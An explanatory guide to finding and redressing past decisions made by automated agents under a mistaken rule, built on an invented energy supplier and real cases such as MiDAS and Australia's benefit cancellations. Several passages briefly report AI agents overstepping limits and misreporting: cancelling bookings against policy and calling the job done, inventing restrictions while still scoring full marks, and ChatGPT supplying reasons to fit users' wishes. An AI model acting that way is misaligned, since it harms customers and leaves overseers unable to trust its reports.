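# Putting right many past decisions made by an automated agent under a mistaken rule

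## What a mistaken rule does when an automated agent applies it many times

Companies and public bodies use automated agents to decide refund requests, benefit claims and loan applications. An automated agent is software that applies a policy to each case and acts on the result, often without anyone reviewing the case. Older agents run on fixed code, while newer ones run on a large language model, an AI system that reads its instructions and the case as text and can operate other software, for instance to issue a payment. If the policy is wrong or the agent misapplies it, thousands of people can get the wrong decision before anyone notices. The organisation then has to find those people and put the decisions right.

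Financial firms in Australia have a duty to do this. Under *Consumer remediation* (2022), published by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, a firm should investigate how far a failure reached and return the people who lost by it, as closely as possible, to the position they would otherwise have been in. Errors in pricing algorithms count as failures. The firm should start without waiting for complaints, because customers very often have no reasonable way of knowing that they have lost anything.

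### An energy supplier and 80,000 refusals

The running example is an invented energy supplier. Over seven months, its agent decides 200,000 refund requests and refuses 80,000 of them. The supplier has instructed the agent to refuse anyone who has missed one payment, but the correct rule allows a refusal only after three missed payments. Full records survive for only 60,000 of the 80,000 refusals. The average refund is £180.

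A mistaken rule is an instruction, policy, formula or learned pattern that makes an agent decide cases differently from how law, contract or stated policy requires. The supplier's instruction is a mistaken rule. An affected decision is any past decision in which the agent used the mistaken rule, so all 200,000 decisions are affected, including the approvals. A wrong decision is an affected decision that would have had a different outcome under the correct rule. The refusal of a customer with two missed payments is wrong, while the refusal of a customer with four is right even though the agent used the mistaken rule.

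The supplier does not yet know how many of the 80,000 refusals were wrong. If all of them were, and £180 is a fair average for them, it would owe £14.4 million before interest, including £3.6 million to people whose records are incomplete. That is the most it would owe, and the true figure depends on how many of the refused customers had missed three payments or more.

### Why one rule does more damage than many slips

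Suppose 10,000 customers have each missed exactly one payment. In one office, many clerks decide their requests, and each clerk independently gets the rule wrong 5% of the time. They wrongly refuse about 500 customers, and the total rarely strays far from that, because its standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 22. In another office, a single instruction governs every request, and there is a 5% chance that somebody wrote it wrongly. The expected number of wrong refusals is again 500, but the errors are correlated because they all come from the same instruction. The actual number is therefore either 0 or 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,180.

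Researchers study the same effect across institutions as algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising in 2021 how a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker yet leave society worse off than noisy, independent evaluators would, because its failures coincide. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the errors of a model that several institutions share as perfectly correlated. That work is about applicants who meet the same model at every bank, but the logic also holds inside one organisation. The supplier's customers meet the same instruction each time they ask, whereas a customer turned away by one clerk might do better with another.

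Correlated errors can also be very hard to notice. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes customer-service agents whose booking software accepts any correctly formed command. When an agent cancels a reservation that policy forbids it to cancel, the cancellation goes through without an error message, and the agent may report the job done. The supplier's errors are even harder to notice because its agent follows its instructions, so a check of decisions against those instructions would pass nearly all of them. If the mistaken rule was there from the first day, the refusal rate stays at about 40%, and a chart of it shows no change that might prompt someone to investigate, even as the agent issues about 11,400 more refusals each month.

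A single complaint can therefore reveal a wider failure, since nearly everyone in the same position will have had the same answer under the shared rule. One bad refusal would be much weaker evidence about other files if the errors were scattered slips. ASIC lists a single complaint among the ways a firm may discover a wider failure, along with whistleblowers, audits and anomalies in the data.

The harm is also concentrated in one group. The supplier's wrong refusals affect people who have missed one or two payments, many of whom were presumably short of money already. Customers with clean records are unaffected, so average satisfaction scores may look fine. The concentration makes repair easier, because one search of payment histories finds most of the people affected, as long as those records still exist.

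### Where the fault can start

ASIC wants firms to find the root cause before they decide who is in scope, because they can tell from the cause when the problem began and whom it affected. In an AI agent, the cause may lie in the written policy, the model's interpretation of it, the data, or a change to the model, prompt or tools.

The supplier's problem is a mistaken written policy. It is easiest to tell when this kind of fault began, because someone wrote the text on a particular day. A better model would not have helped, because an agent that follows instructions more reliably also applies the wrong threshold more reliably.

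Sometimes the policy is right and the model misreads it. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested an agent running on GPT 5.4, an OpenAI model since superseded, on simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service. A task counted as passed only if the agent got it right in all four of four attempts. The average score was 0.42. It rose to 0.62 when a second program tracked where the agent was in the required procedure, and the telecom score rose from 0.19 to 0.61. Many of these failures are procedural. *PolicyGuard* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues a refund without first checking who is asking. A chatbot may also fill a gap in its instructions by inventing an answer that sounds like policy, and PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for such answers. A misreading becomes a mistaken rule when the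 model repeats it in case after case, for instance by taking "three missed payments" to mean a missed payment in any of the last three months.

Wrong or missing data can lead an agent to a wrong decision even when the policy is good and the agent interprets it correctly. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) tests agents on actions that look proper given everything the agent can see but break policy because of a fact it cannot see. Wu and Gong read all 600 records of runs by five leading models and changed the label originally given to the case in 32 of them (5.3%). A reviewer who relies on how cases were designed, without reading what the agent did, will get some wrong. At the supplier, the billing system might record a payment that is one day late as missed. Running the agent again on the same data would repeat the error, even with the threshold corrected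 to three.

The remaining cause is a change of model, prompt or tool. In March and April 2026, three changes made Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, perform worse. One altered a default setting for how much the model reasons, one was a fault in how the product stored earlier work, and one was an instruction to be less wordy, which the company added on April 16 and withdrew on April 20. Anthropic explains that each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and that early reports were hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback. According to InfoQ (2026), staff were using different versions from the public, and the company's tests were too narrow to pick up a 3% drop in quality. InfoQ (2025) reports that three infrastructure faults in August and September 2025 were also mistaken at first for ordinary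 variation. None of these episodes involved decisions about people's money, but a small edit to a refund agent's prompt could change which refunds it refuses and be just as hard to notice.

### How an agent differs from a fixed program

A fixed program that applies a mistaken rule gives the same answer each time it processes the same file, and its code shows why. A reviewer can therefore run the old code on old files to find out whom the mistake affected. This is little comfort to the people affected. *'I just wanted to give up'* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) reports on Marie Noon of Michigan, who was eligible for Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. She lost that coverage in 2025 because of an error in the state's benefits system, and the state reversed the error only after months of pushback.

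A language-model agent may answer the same file differently on different runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this by running each task several times and recording p, the share of runs that succeed. The consistency score for the task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 when every run ends the same way and 0 when the runs split evenly. The same formula works if p is the share of runs that end in a refusal. If, in nine runs out of ten, the supplier's agent refuses a refund to a customer with one missed payment, the score is 0.64, and about one such customer in ten got a refund despite the instruction. The agent's decisions about these customers are therefore strongly but not perfectly correlated.

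This complicates a review, because payment histories show only who was exposed to the rule, and reviewers need the log to find out who lost by it. An approval may also be wrong, if the agent let through somebody with four missed payments. The wording of a request can matter too. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". They tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, so a newer model does not remove the problem by itself.

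Another difficulty is that the reasons an agent gives may not match its decisions. A fixed program typically attaches a code to a refusal, whereas an agent writes prose. *Beyond Task Completion*, a 2026 paper on how to score agents, describes a simulated airline conversation in which an agent correctly tells a customer that the ticket is non-refundable, then offers to cancel it anyway with a $100 certificate, and later invents a restriction on travel insurance. The agent still received full marks on the test because the conversation ended before any cancellation reached the database. If the supplier searches its refusal letters for the words "missed payment", it will overlook the letters that gave some other reason. The number of payments the customer had missed by the date of the decision is better evidence than anything the agent wrote.

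Finally, the supplier may have changed the agent several times over the seven months, perhaps swapping the model once and editing the prompt a dozen times, and the error rate may differ between versions. A reviewer would sort the decisions into cohorts, groups that share a feature relevant to the error, such as a date, a product or a software version. If the supplier kept no record of its versions, the reviewer has to group the decisions by date instead.

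### What has happened with deployed AI so far

In the nearest documented case, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used an AI tool in autumn 2025 to sort the résumés of new recruits. Recruits with a law enforcement background take four weeks of training online, and the rest take eight weeks in person. The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* reports that two unnamed officials told NBC News the tool put everyone with the word "officer" in their résumé on the short course, even people who had written that they hoped to become one. The Daily Beast reports that the agency found the error more than a month into its hiring surge. Staff then went through the résumés by hand and began calling recruits back for training. The officials did not know how many recruits the error had affected, though they said field offices give further instruction.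 The people most at risk from the error were members of the public whom undertrained officers might arrest, and The Independent mentions no review of arrests.

A larger correction came through the courts. In April 2025 the US government terminated more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body, had asked ChatGPT about the grants, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion), according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*. The law firm Feldesman reports that, by the court's account, terms such as "history" and "culture" were enough to mark a grant. In May 2026 a federal judge held the terminations unlawful. The Authors Guild notes that because the suit was a class action, the order covers every grantee without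 the need for separate cases. The order rescinds the termination letters but doesn't require immediate payment of the grants, which were worth over $100 million according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. The judge also thought it would hardly be surprising if ChatGPT had inferred what its users wanted and supplied reasons to match, which is one more reason to distrust an AI system's explanations of its decisions. Still, people consulted a chatbot here for a single round of cuts, rather than leaving the decisions to an automated agent. The ruling rested on the Constitution and the lack of legal authority, so it would have stood even if the sorting had been flawless.

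The evidence for other cases is weaker. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reports that US Veterans Affairs employees say an automated claims tool makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. *How to tackle agentic drift and build trust at scale* (Amla, 2026) mentions a customer-service agent that began approving refunds against company policy, but this is an anecdote from an executive whose firm sells consulting. As a remedy for the Claude Code faults, Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers on April 23, whether or not the faults had affected their work. This was quick, and the company didn't have to work out whose sessions had suffered.

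As of December 2026, no large public redress exercise is on record for a deployed AI agent that applied a wrong policy to people for weeks or months. Some firms may have settled such cases privately, and others may not have noticed them yet.

### The order of the work, and the older cases

An organised re-examination of past decisions, to find the errors and the people they harmed, is a lookback review. What it gives those people is redress: money, a corrected decision, a repaired record or an apology. For the supplier the work runs roughly in this order:

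1. Stop the rule, secure the records and list every decision it touched. The review period runs from the rule's first use to its last.
2. Decide the cases again under the correct rule, using the facts as they stood at the time. This is re-decision.
3. Where there are too many files to check, draw a sample and estimate how many decisions were wrong.
4. Choose, cohort by cohort, between checking every file and paying everyone a set sum. The 20,000 refusals without full records will need assumptions in the customer's favour.
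5. Calculate what each person should get, including something for harm beyond the refund itself, such as a debt that the refusal caused.
6. Find the people, pay them and hear their disputes.
7. Check the staff and systems doing all this, which can make mistakes of their own.

ASIC expects some of these stages to overlap and firms to go back a stage when new information turns up. An organisation can shorten the process by cancelling every affected decision at once, and a legislature can do so by declaring the old rule lawful after the fact.

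Most of the evidence on how well such decisions can be put right predates AI agents. In Robodebt, the Australian government claimed debts from welfare recipients by averaging their income. It decided in 2020 to reduce those debts to zero, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission*. Income apportionment, also in Australia, unlawfully spread welfare recipients' earnings across payment periods. In the US foreclosure review, banks had to hire consultants to look for errors in past foreclosures. In UK motor finance, lenders paid car dealers commissions that many buyers didn't know about.

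All of these cases resemble the supplier's, in that one practice harmed many people, most of whom did not know it, and the records got worse with time. Their lessons about tracing people, calculating losses and handling disputes should apply well, since these tasks depend little on who or what made the decision. Their lessons about reconstructing the decision apply less well, because human sellers and clerks did much of the original work in several of the cases. A reviewer often had to guess what a seller had said in person years before, whereas an agent may leave a full transcript. But a reviewer can still ask a clerk how they understood the rule, while the model version that made a refusal in the supplier's second month may no longer be running.

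## Stopping the rule and finding every decision it touched

Suppose the supplier first hears of its mistake from one customer, who missed a single payment, got no refund, and has written in with a copy of the terms. The easy response is to pay this customer and close the complaint. Whether the supplier also checks for other wrong decisions depends on what it treats as a reason to investigate.

### What should trigger a review

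ASIC requires a financial firm to start a review once a failure may have caused customers loss, even if no loss has been proved. This includes failures by current and former service providers, so a firm with a faulty AI agent cannot leave the matter to the vendor that supplied the model.

The duty also doesn't depend on whether the law requires the firm to report the failure. In one of ASIC's invented examples, a systems error causes an insurer to ignore information customers sent, and some of them overpay. The insurer decides against a review because it doesn't have to report the error. ASIC says it should have gone ahead, because the decision should depend on whether customers lost money. The same reasoning applies to errors in pricing algorithms, even small ones. ASIC adds that putting a known failure in a queue does not count as starting a review. The guide binds only licensed financial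 and credit firms in Australia, so the energy supplier would follow it as good practice.

A single complaint can reveal an error that affects thousands of cases. *Making things right*, by Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman (Anderson, 2023), whose office investigates complaints about federal agencies, describes one received in 2018. While investigating it, the Ombudsman's staff found that a computer system had been miscalculating incomes for child support, which affected 47,488 cases. Agencies do not reliably look for such errors themselves. In March 2026, the Ombudsman's *Financial Remedies for Government wrongs* (2026) criticised four agencies for, among other things, failing to correct large-scale errors proactively.

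In an afternoon, the supplier can count the refused customers who had missed only one or two payments and find out whether the complaint it received is part of a wider problem. A handful would suggest isolated mistakes that ordinary complaints staff can fix, while tens of thousands would require a review.

### Stopping or narrowing the agent

Before anyone edits the agent, somebody should save its current prompt, model version and settings, along with the policy documents it reads. This takes minutes, and a hurried correction might otherwise overwrite the best evidence of what the rule was.

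The supplier can leave the agent running. The mistaken rule is stricter than the correct one, so nearly everyone the agent approves would also qualify under the correct rule. The supplier can let the approvals through, about 17,000 a month, and send every intended refusal to a member of staff. If the rule had been too generous, the supplier would let refusals through and send approvals to staff. Where nobody can tell whether the errors favour approval or refusal, as with faulty data, it is safest to hold every decision until someone has looked at it.

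Staff also need to look for copies of the rule. It may appear in telephone scripts, on the help page, in the prompt of a second agent that serves another brand, or in the tests that the supplier runs on new versions. A test that scores a refusal after one missed payment as correct would steer the next version back to the old rule.

A recent Australian case shows how long it can take to stop a mistaken rule. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, people on unemployment benefits can lose their payments if they repeatedly fail to meet requirements such as attending appointments. Until April 2022, the law required officials to cancel a payment after persistent failures without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so that officials would first consider whether cancellation suited the person's circumstances. But the software was not updated, and it went on cancelling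 payments as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people by July 2024.

Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023, while advising the employment department on something else. The department took almost six weeks to formally ask for advice, received a draft in March 2024, and stopped the cancellations on 4 July, almost ten months after the warning. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have stopped in September, when it knew only of a risk, but thought the draft gave the department enough to act on. The final advice did not arrive until September 2024, so the department was evidently able to stop without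 it.

A delay of ten months at the supplier would add about 114,000 refusals to the original 80,000. The supplier needs much less certainty to pause refusals than to start deciding old ones again, because it can still refuse a request it has held for a fortnight, while a customer it wrongly refuses may borrow money before the mistake is corrected. The case for waiting is that a pause would disrupt lawful work if the doubt proved unfounded.

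After the department stopped the first rule, the system cancelled the payments of another 45 people under a neighbouring provision that worked in a similar way. The department did not pause decisions under that provision until 24 September 2024, and it paused two more similar kinds of decision in March 2025.

### Suspending what the old decisions are still doing

A refusal made in April can still be harming the customer in October. The supplier may be chasing the customer for a balance that the refund would have cleared, reporting the debt to a credit agency, or threatening to cut off the supply. It should suspend these actions for all 80,000 refused customers, including those who turn out to have missed three payments or more, because some customers cannot wait while it works out which ones those are. It should also pause any deadline for challenging a refusal.

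The organisation should impose the suspension without waiting to be asked and leave it in place until each case is resolved. In the income apportionment affair, Services Australia had known since October 2020 that the basis of its decisions was doubtful, but it did not pause them until mid-2021. People who wanted it to stop collecting a debt under review had to ask. *Accountability in Action* (Anderson, 2023) found that these pauses typically ran for three or six months, after which people had to ring again. By December 2022 the agency had paused recovery of 7,341 such debts, and people had already repaid another 2,392. It was unclear whether the agency was still collecting the rest. One person complained that it had taken money from a tax return while its staff were saying that collection was on hold.

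### Keeping the records and settling the correct rule

Many systems delete old files automatically, so ASIC wants firms to secure evidence as early as possible, including evidence that outside companies hold. For an AI agent, this means telling the model vendor, the telephone provider and anyone else with logs to stop deleting them.

Suppose the supplier's rule ran from 1 March to 30 September, and its systems delete the file on a refused request after 180 days. By the day the rule stops, the files from before 3 April are gone, covering about 12,000 refusals. If the supplier takes another 20 days to turn off the deletion, it loses about 7,500 more. That could leave it with full records for only 60,000 refusals. Staff can preserve everything first and work out later which records allow a case to be decided again.

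Somebody also has to write down the correct rule, with a lawyer's help. Reviewers applying "three missed payments" to 80,000 people need to know whether a payment that arrives one day late counts as missed, whether the three have to fall within a year, and how to treat a payment that the customer was disputing at the time. If the terms changed in June, the supplier needs one version of the rule for requests made before the change and another for those made after it. If reviewers settle these points file by file, they will settle them differently and introduce many small errors.

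The law can take a long time to settle. In the income apportionment case, the agencies accepted that the old method was unlawful but, three years after learning of the problem, still had no agreed way to recalculate the old payments. Anderson thought it reasonable not to recalculate on doubtful legal grounds, since the agencies might have had to do the work twice. But Anderson criticised them for not preparing in the meantime, when they could have chosen a sample size, listed the payments and set a budget. The supplier could likewise build its list of refused customers before anyone decides what to do about late payments.

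### Finding the cause

A failure may have several causes, and ASIC asks firms to establish what happened, how and why. In the benefit cancellations, the immediate cause was software that did not account for a change in the law's wording from "must" to "may". The underlying cause was a misunderstanding inside the employment department. Its policy team thought the lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers thought the policy team understood what the new wording would mean. Services Australia, which ran the payments, asked about the change before the bill reached Parliament and accepted the department's assurance that its processes could stay as they were.

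Quality checks missed the error for more than a year. The Commonwealth Ombudsman explains that the department's checks looked mainly at the content of decisions, and that both agencies assumed the automation was consistent with the law. Someone should therefore compare an AI agent's decisions with the original law or contract as well as with the prompt.

To test a suspected cause, the supplier can take, say, 200 refusals of customers who had missed one or two payments and run them again on a copy of the agent that cannot issue refunds or send letters. It corrects the threshold to three and changes nothing else. If nearly all the refusals become approvals, the instruction explains them. Any that remain refusals need another explanation, such as a billing system that records late payments as missed. The agent's answers can vary, so the supplier should run each file several times with the old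 instruction and several times with the new one. The test is weaker if the vendor has withdrawn the model version that made the decisions, since a newer model might interpret the old instruction differently.

The answer affects where the reviewers look next.

| Cause | What dates its first use | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken policy text | The day the text went live, or the day the law or contract changed | Every agent, script and web page that carries the text |
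| The model misreads a correct policy | The day that model version began handling cases | Other policies with similar wording |
| Wrong or missing data | The day the data first went wrong, perhaps long before the agent existed | Every decision that relies on the same data, including decisions by staff |
| A change of model, prompt or tool | The release record for each group of users | Everything else in the same release |

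The repair also needs testing. The employment department's fixes for two earlier software errors produced a third error, which imposed 99 wrong penalties on 73 people.

### Dating the first and last use

Under ASIC's guide, the review period starts on the date on which the firm reasonably suspects the failure first happened and caused someone a loss. For a mistaken instruction, this is usually the day it went live, which may be weeks after someone approved the wording. The supplier should also check whether it tried the agent on a few customers before the official launch, because those trial decisions affected them too.

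A rule can also become mistaken even if nobody changes it. The benefit cancellations became unlawful on 8 April 2022 because the law changed that day. A record of software releases would not have shown the change in the law, so a reviewer needs a history of the law and the contract terms as well as the history of the agent.

The mistaken rule may have been used after it was corrected. Some requests may have been queued with the agent's decision already attached, one server may have kept an old copy of the prompt, and staff hearing appeals in October may still have been following the old guidance. The supplier can check by searching for any refusal after 30 September of a customer with fewer than three missed payments. If there are any, the review period has to be extended to cover them.

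Firms have a motive to choose a short review period. ASIC accepts that a firm may have to limit the period if it destroyed old records in good faith, but asks it to consider first whether it can cover the missing years with beneficial assumptions. A review period of more than seven years may be a sign that the firm has spent too little on finding its errors. People affected by decisions outside the review period keep any right they have to complain or seek compensation elsewhere.

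About a year after the guide came out, ASIC reviewed how some large financial institutions had written it into their own policies. Some policies required staff to obtain unnecessary approvals before a review period could exceed a certain number of years, which ASIC said could narrow the period inappropriately. ASIC examined policies and procedures, and did not report how many customers, if any, had lost out as a result. Under such a policy, staff have to justify only the longer period, and the manager who decides may also be responsible for the cost. A firm could instead require approval for any period that starts later than the first suspected use of the mistaken rule.

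### Sorting the decisions into cohorts

Once the supplier has its dates, it can list all 200,000 decisions and sort them by anything that might have changed the chance of error, starting with the agent's version. If the supplier swapped models on 1 June, the refusals before and after that date belong in different cohorts. Channel matters if the web form asked customers for their payment history but the telephone agent looked it up. The type of decision also matters, since a refund on a closed account may follow different terms from a refund for an overestimated bill.

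Two models, three channels and two types of refund give 12 cohorts, which is manageable. If the supplier also separated each of a dozen prompt edits, it could have well over a hundred, some with only a few refusals. It makes sense to merge prompt versions whose edits had nothing to do with refunds, after someone has read the edits and confirmed this.

A decision's date may not show which version made it. Companies often release a new version to a small share of users before releasing it to more. If the supplier sent 10% of requests to the new model in May, some of May's decisions belong with June's. Sorting them correctly requires a log that records which version made each decision.

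ASIC's *Making it right* (2022), a practical companion to the regulatory guide, suggests working in tranches, so that a firm can start redress for one group once it knows enough about it, while still investigating the others. Groups that are easy to resolve, or likely to be in financial difficulty, can go first. At the supplier, customers with complete records and one missed payment could get their money while reviewers are still debating late payments.

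Grouping cases into cohorts helps organise the work, but it should not lead to people being quietly left out. In the child support case, Services Australia said in 2019 that it would reassess every affected case. In July 2021 it decided to correct only the 31,685 that were still active or had money outstanding, and to leave the other 15,803, which were closed with nothing owing. Anderson found no evidence that the agency had considered those closed cases on their merits, even through a sample, or estimated how much money the errors involved. The agency had offered to look again if a parent questioned an assessment, but the parents had no reason to know anything was wrong. After the Ombudsman intervened, the agency gathered more data, took outside legal advice and agreed to act on the closed cases too.

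ASIC has an "if not, why not" test for whether a problem affected a customer. A firm that thinks a customer was not affected should be able to produce the evidence.

### Testing the boundaries

The supplier now has a start date, an end date, a list of products and a list of outcomes, any of which could be wrong. In a boundary test, the supplier checks decisions from just outside each limit for the same error.

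ASIC gives a hypothetical example of how to choose which years to review. In 2022 a small advice firm learns that an adviser who joined in 2014 has recently given unsuitable advice about high-risk investments. The firm samples the adviser's files from every year since 2014 and finds bad advice from 2018 onwards but none before. It then reviews the advice from 2018 to 2022 and keeps the older files in case it has to go back further. Sampling by year suits a person because their habits may drift, but an agent tends to change on the day somebody modifies it, so the supplier should sample every version, including any that ran for only a week.

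Products are easier to overlook. In another of ASIC's examples, a firm samples the files of three advisers and feels certain that only their insurance advice was poor. During the full review, it discovers that one of them also gave bad pension advice, so it samples that too and widens the scope. In a third example, an insurer finds a discount error in one brand. It checks its other brands only after pressure from the regulator, and finds more pricing errors.

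In the benefits case, the neighbouring provision may have affected far more people than the one the department first examined. The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes concerns about cancellations under it and cites a September 2025 Guardian report on an analysis that put the number of Australians with illegally cancelled payments above 300,000, compared with 964 people in the first group. The Ombudsman has not made a finding on the larger figure, but if it is right, a review confined to the first provision would have missed nearly all of those people.

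The supplier can test its dates without sampling, because a search of payment histories will cover every refusal in February and October. If it finds wrong refusals in February, it checks January, and keeps going back until it finds a month with none. To test other boundaries, a reviewer would need to read a selection of files. These would include part refunds, requests that customers withdrew, perhaps because the agent told them they would fail, and any payment plans and goodwill credits the agent handles from the same prompt.

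Finding no errors in a small sample is weak evidence that there are none elsewhere. If 2% of payment-plan decisions are wrong, a reviewer who reads 50 of them has a 36% chance of finding no errors (0.98 to the power of 50). Before the review starts, the supplier should decide how many files to read and what result would make it widen the scope.

The organisation should also go back to complaints it has already rejected, because whoever handled them may have checked the decision against the mistaken instruction and found that it complied. ASIC asks firms to identify earlier complaints that fall within a review, consider whether closed matters need another look, and have a way to consider people who come forward after the review ends. If one of those people turns out to have lost money, the review's original scope probably needs correcting too.

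Some people have already taken their case to a tribunal or a court. In the income apportionment affair, the agencies were unwilling to look at past tribunal decisions, which they regarded as legally final, or at underpayments, because the law limits arrears. They had also not committed to sampling debts already referred for prosecution, except for 69 where the cases were still before the courts. In November 2023, two people were in prison after convictions in cases that involved income apportionment. Anderson accepted that there were legal obstacles but objected to ruling people out before anyone had assessed how the error affected them, because agencies can pay discretionary compensation or ask for a change in the law.

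### People who are not in the decision table

The list of 200,000 decisions contains everyone who made a request and received an answer. Some people lost money without getting that far.

A customer might ask the supplier's chat agent, "I missed a payment in March, can I still get a refund?" If the agent says no, the customer may never apply, and the refund system will have no record of a refusal. The supplier can search its transcripts for customers who asked about refunds and did not apply within about a month, then compare them with the payment records. It can also estimate how many such customers there are. If 60% of customers with one or two missed payments who asked about refunds applied before March, and only 45% did during the review period, the agent may have discouraged about 15 in every 100. Other things could explain the gap, such as a change to the web form. Customers who read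 the rule on the help page may also decide not to apply, and they leave no transcript, so the supplier would have to look for people who were due a refund and never asked for one.

Others were harmed by a later decision that relied on the first. The supplier might refuse a second request because of the earlier refusal, or put a customer on a prepayment meter because of a debt that the refund would have cleared. In the benefits system, two software errors kept 1,165 people too long in what officials call the Penalty Zone, where each further failure can cost somebody a week's payment or more. A penalty could therefore follow the zone's rules and still be wrong, because the person should already have left the zone. To trace such cases, staff need a list of every system that reads the outcome of a refund request. An AI agent adds a risk that older systems lack, because it may read the customer's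 whole history before answering and treat its own earlier refusal as a reason to refuse again.

### People whom the mistake favoured

Reviewers will also find people who got more than they should have. At the supplier, these are customers with three or more missed payments whom the agent approved despite its instructions.

There are serious arguments for asking for the money back. It came from other customers or the public. People in the same position whom the agent correctly refused might fairly ask why those paid by mistake should keep it. A public body may also be legally required to recover it. Australian social security law, for example, requires Services Australia to recover overpayments, though it allows the agency to waive some debts.

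The arguments against asking for money back are usually stronger where the person did nothing wrong. They may have spent the money in good faith, and they would be paying for someone else's mistake. Anderson notes that recalculation in income apportionment cases could reveal new debts. These would come to light only because the agency was correcting its own unlawful method, and they would fall on people who had followed the rules for reporting income. Anderson encouraged the agencies to consider waiving them. A review that sends out bills may also frighten people away, including people who are owed money.

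Mistakes in child support are harder to correct, because an error in one parent's favour is at the other's expense. Anderson suggested that the agency look for a remedy that leaves neither parent worse off, which would presumably mean using public money.

The supplier would do better to let wrongly approved customers keep the money and pursue only those who deceived it. If 1% of its 120,000 approvals were wrong, it paid out about £216,000 that it did not owe, compared with the £14.4 million it might owe to the people it refused. Collecting an average of £180 from each of 1,200 people would use up much of that £216,000. The supplier should still record the decisions as wrong so that later agents do not learn from them. It should announce this policy before it starts contacting people, so that nobody hesitates to reply.

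### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require companies to correct faulty systems that it classes as high-risk and to warn others about them. These include many systems used to decide on public benefits or score people's credit.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a provider is broadly the company that develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think a high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform its distributors and, where applicable, the organisations that use it. If the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system and has reason to think it presents such a risk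 must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay. Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them.

As of December 2026, none of these high-risk duties applies yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the deadlines were extended by an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, such as those for benefits and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of a regulated product.

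Article 26 will also require organisations to keep any logs they control from a high-risk system for at least six months. Six months would not have been long enough for the supplier, whose rule ran for seven months, and an energy company's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. Articles 20 and 26 deal with the faulty system and who must be told about it, but neither requires anyone to reopen the decisions the system has already made.

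## Deciding past cases again under the correct rule

The supplier now has full records for 60,000 refusals and the correct rule in writing. To decide a case again, a reviewer establishes the facts as they stood on the day of the refusal, applies the correct rule to them, compares the result with what the agent did, and records why the two differ.

Suppose that on 12 June the agent refused a refund to a customer who missed payments in February, April and August. The reviewer ignores the August payment because it was missed after the decision. That leaves two missed payments, so the reviewer concludes that the customer should have had the refund. The reviewer also records that the wrong threshold caused the refusal, so that the supplier can distinguish this case from one caused by a billing error.

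The agent may not have had all the facts. If the customer paid on time in April but the billing system credited the money to another account, the customer had missed only one payment by June, even if the agent couldn't see the April payment. The full facts can also count against a customer. If the terms set a deadline for requests and this one arrived too late, the refusal may have been right for a reason the agent never gave. The reviewer should check that the supplier was enforcing the deadline on other customers at the time, because otherwise it would be adding a new requirement after the event.

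### How Michigan reviewed its fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency had to do this work on a large scale. From October 2013 to August 2015 it used software called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to find and punish benefit fraud. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), MiDAS compared people's benefit claims with the quarterly wages their employers reported. If an employer had not broken the wages down by week, the software spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Someone who earned all of the quarter's wages in January and claimed benefits in March would therefore appear to have been working while claiming.

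MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire, sometimes to an out-of-date address or an online account they no longer checked. If no answer arrived within 10 days, or 14 by post, it recorded a finding of deliberate fraud. People who answered had to pick an explanation from a list. Some choices, including "I needed the money", led to a finding of fraud even if the person had denied giving false information on purpose. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, and the state collected it from tax refunds and wages.

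People had to decide the cases again, because MiDAS had no way to judge intent and would have produced the same findings. By August 2017 they had reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). They reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made by itself and 44% of the 22,589 that involved staff, or about 70% overall. A higher figure of 93%, in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), covers only some of the cases.

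These percentages measure how often the state could not support a finding of fraud. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The reviewers also overturned every finding based on a person's failure to answer the questionnaire, without needing to know what the person would have said.

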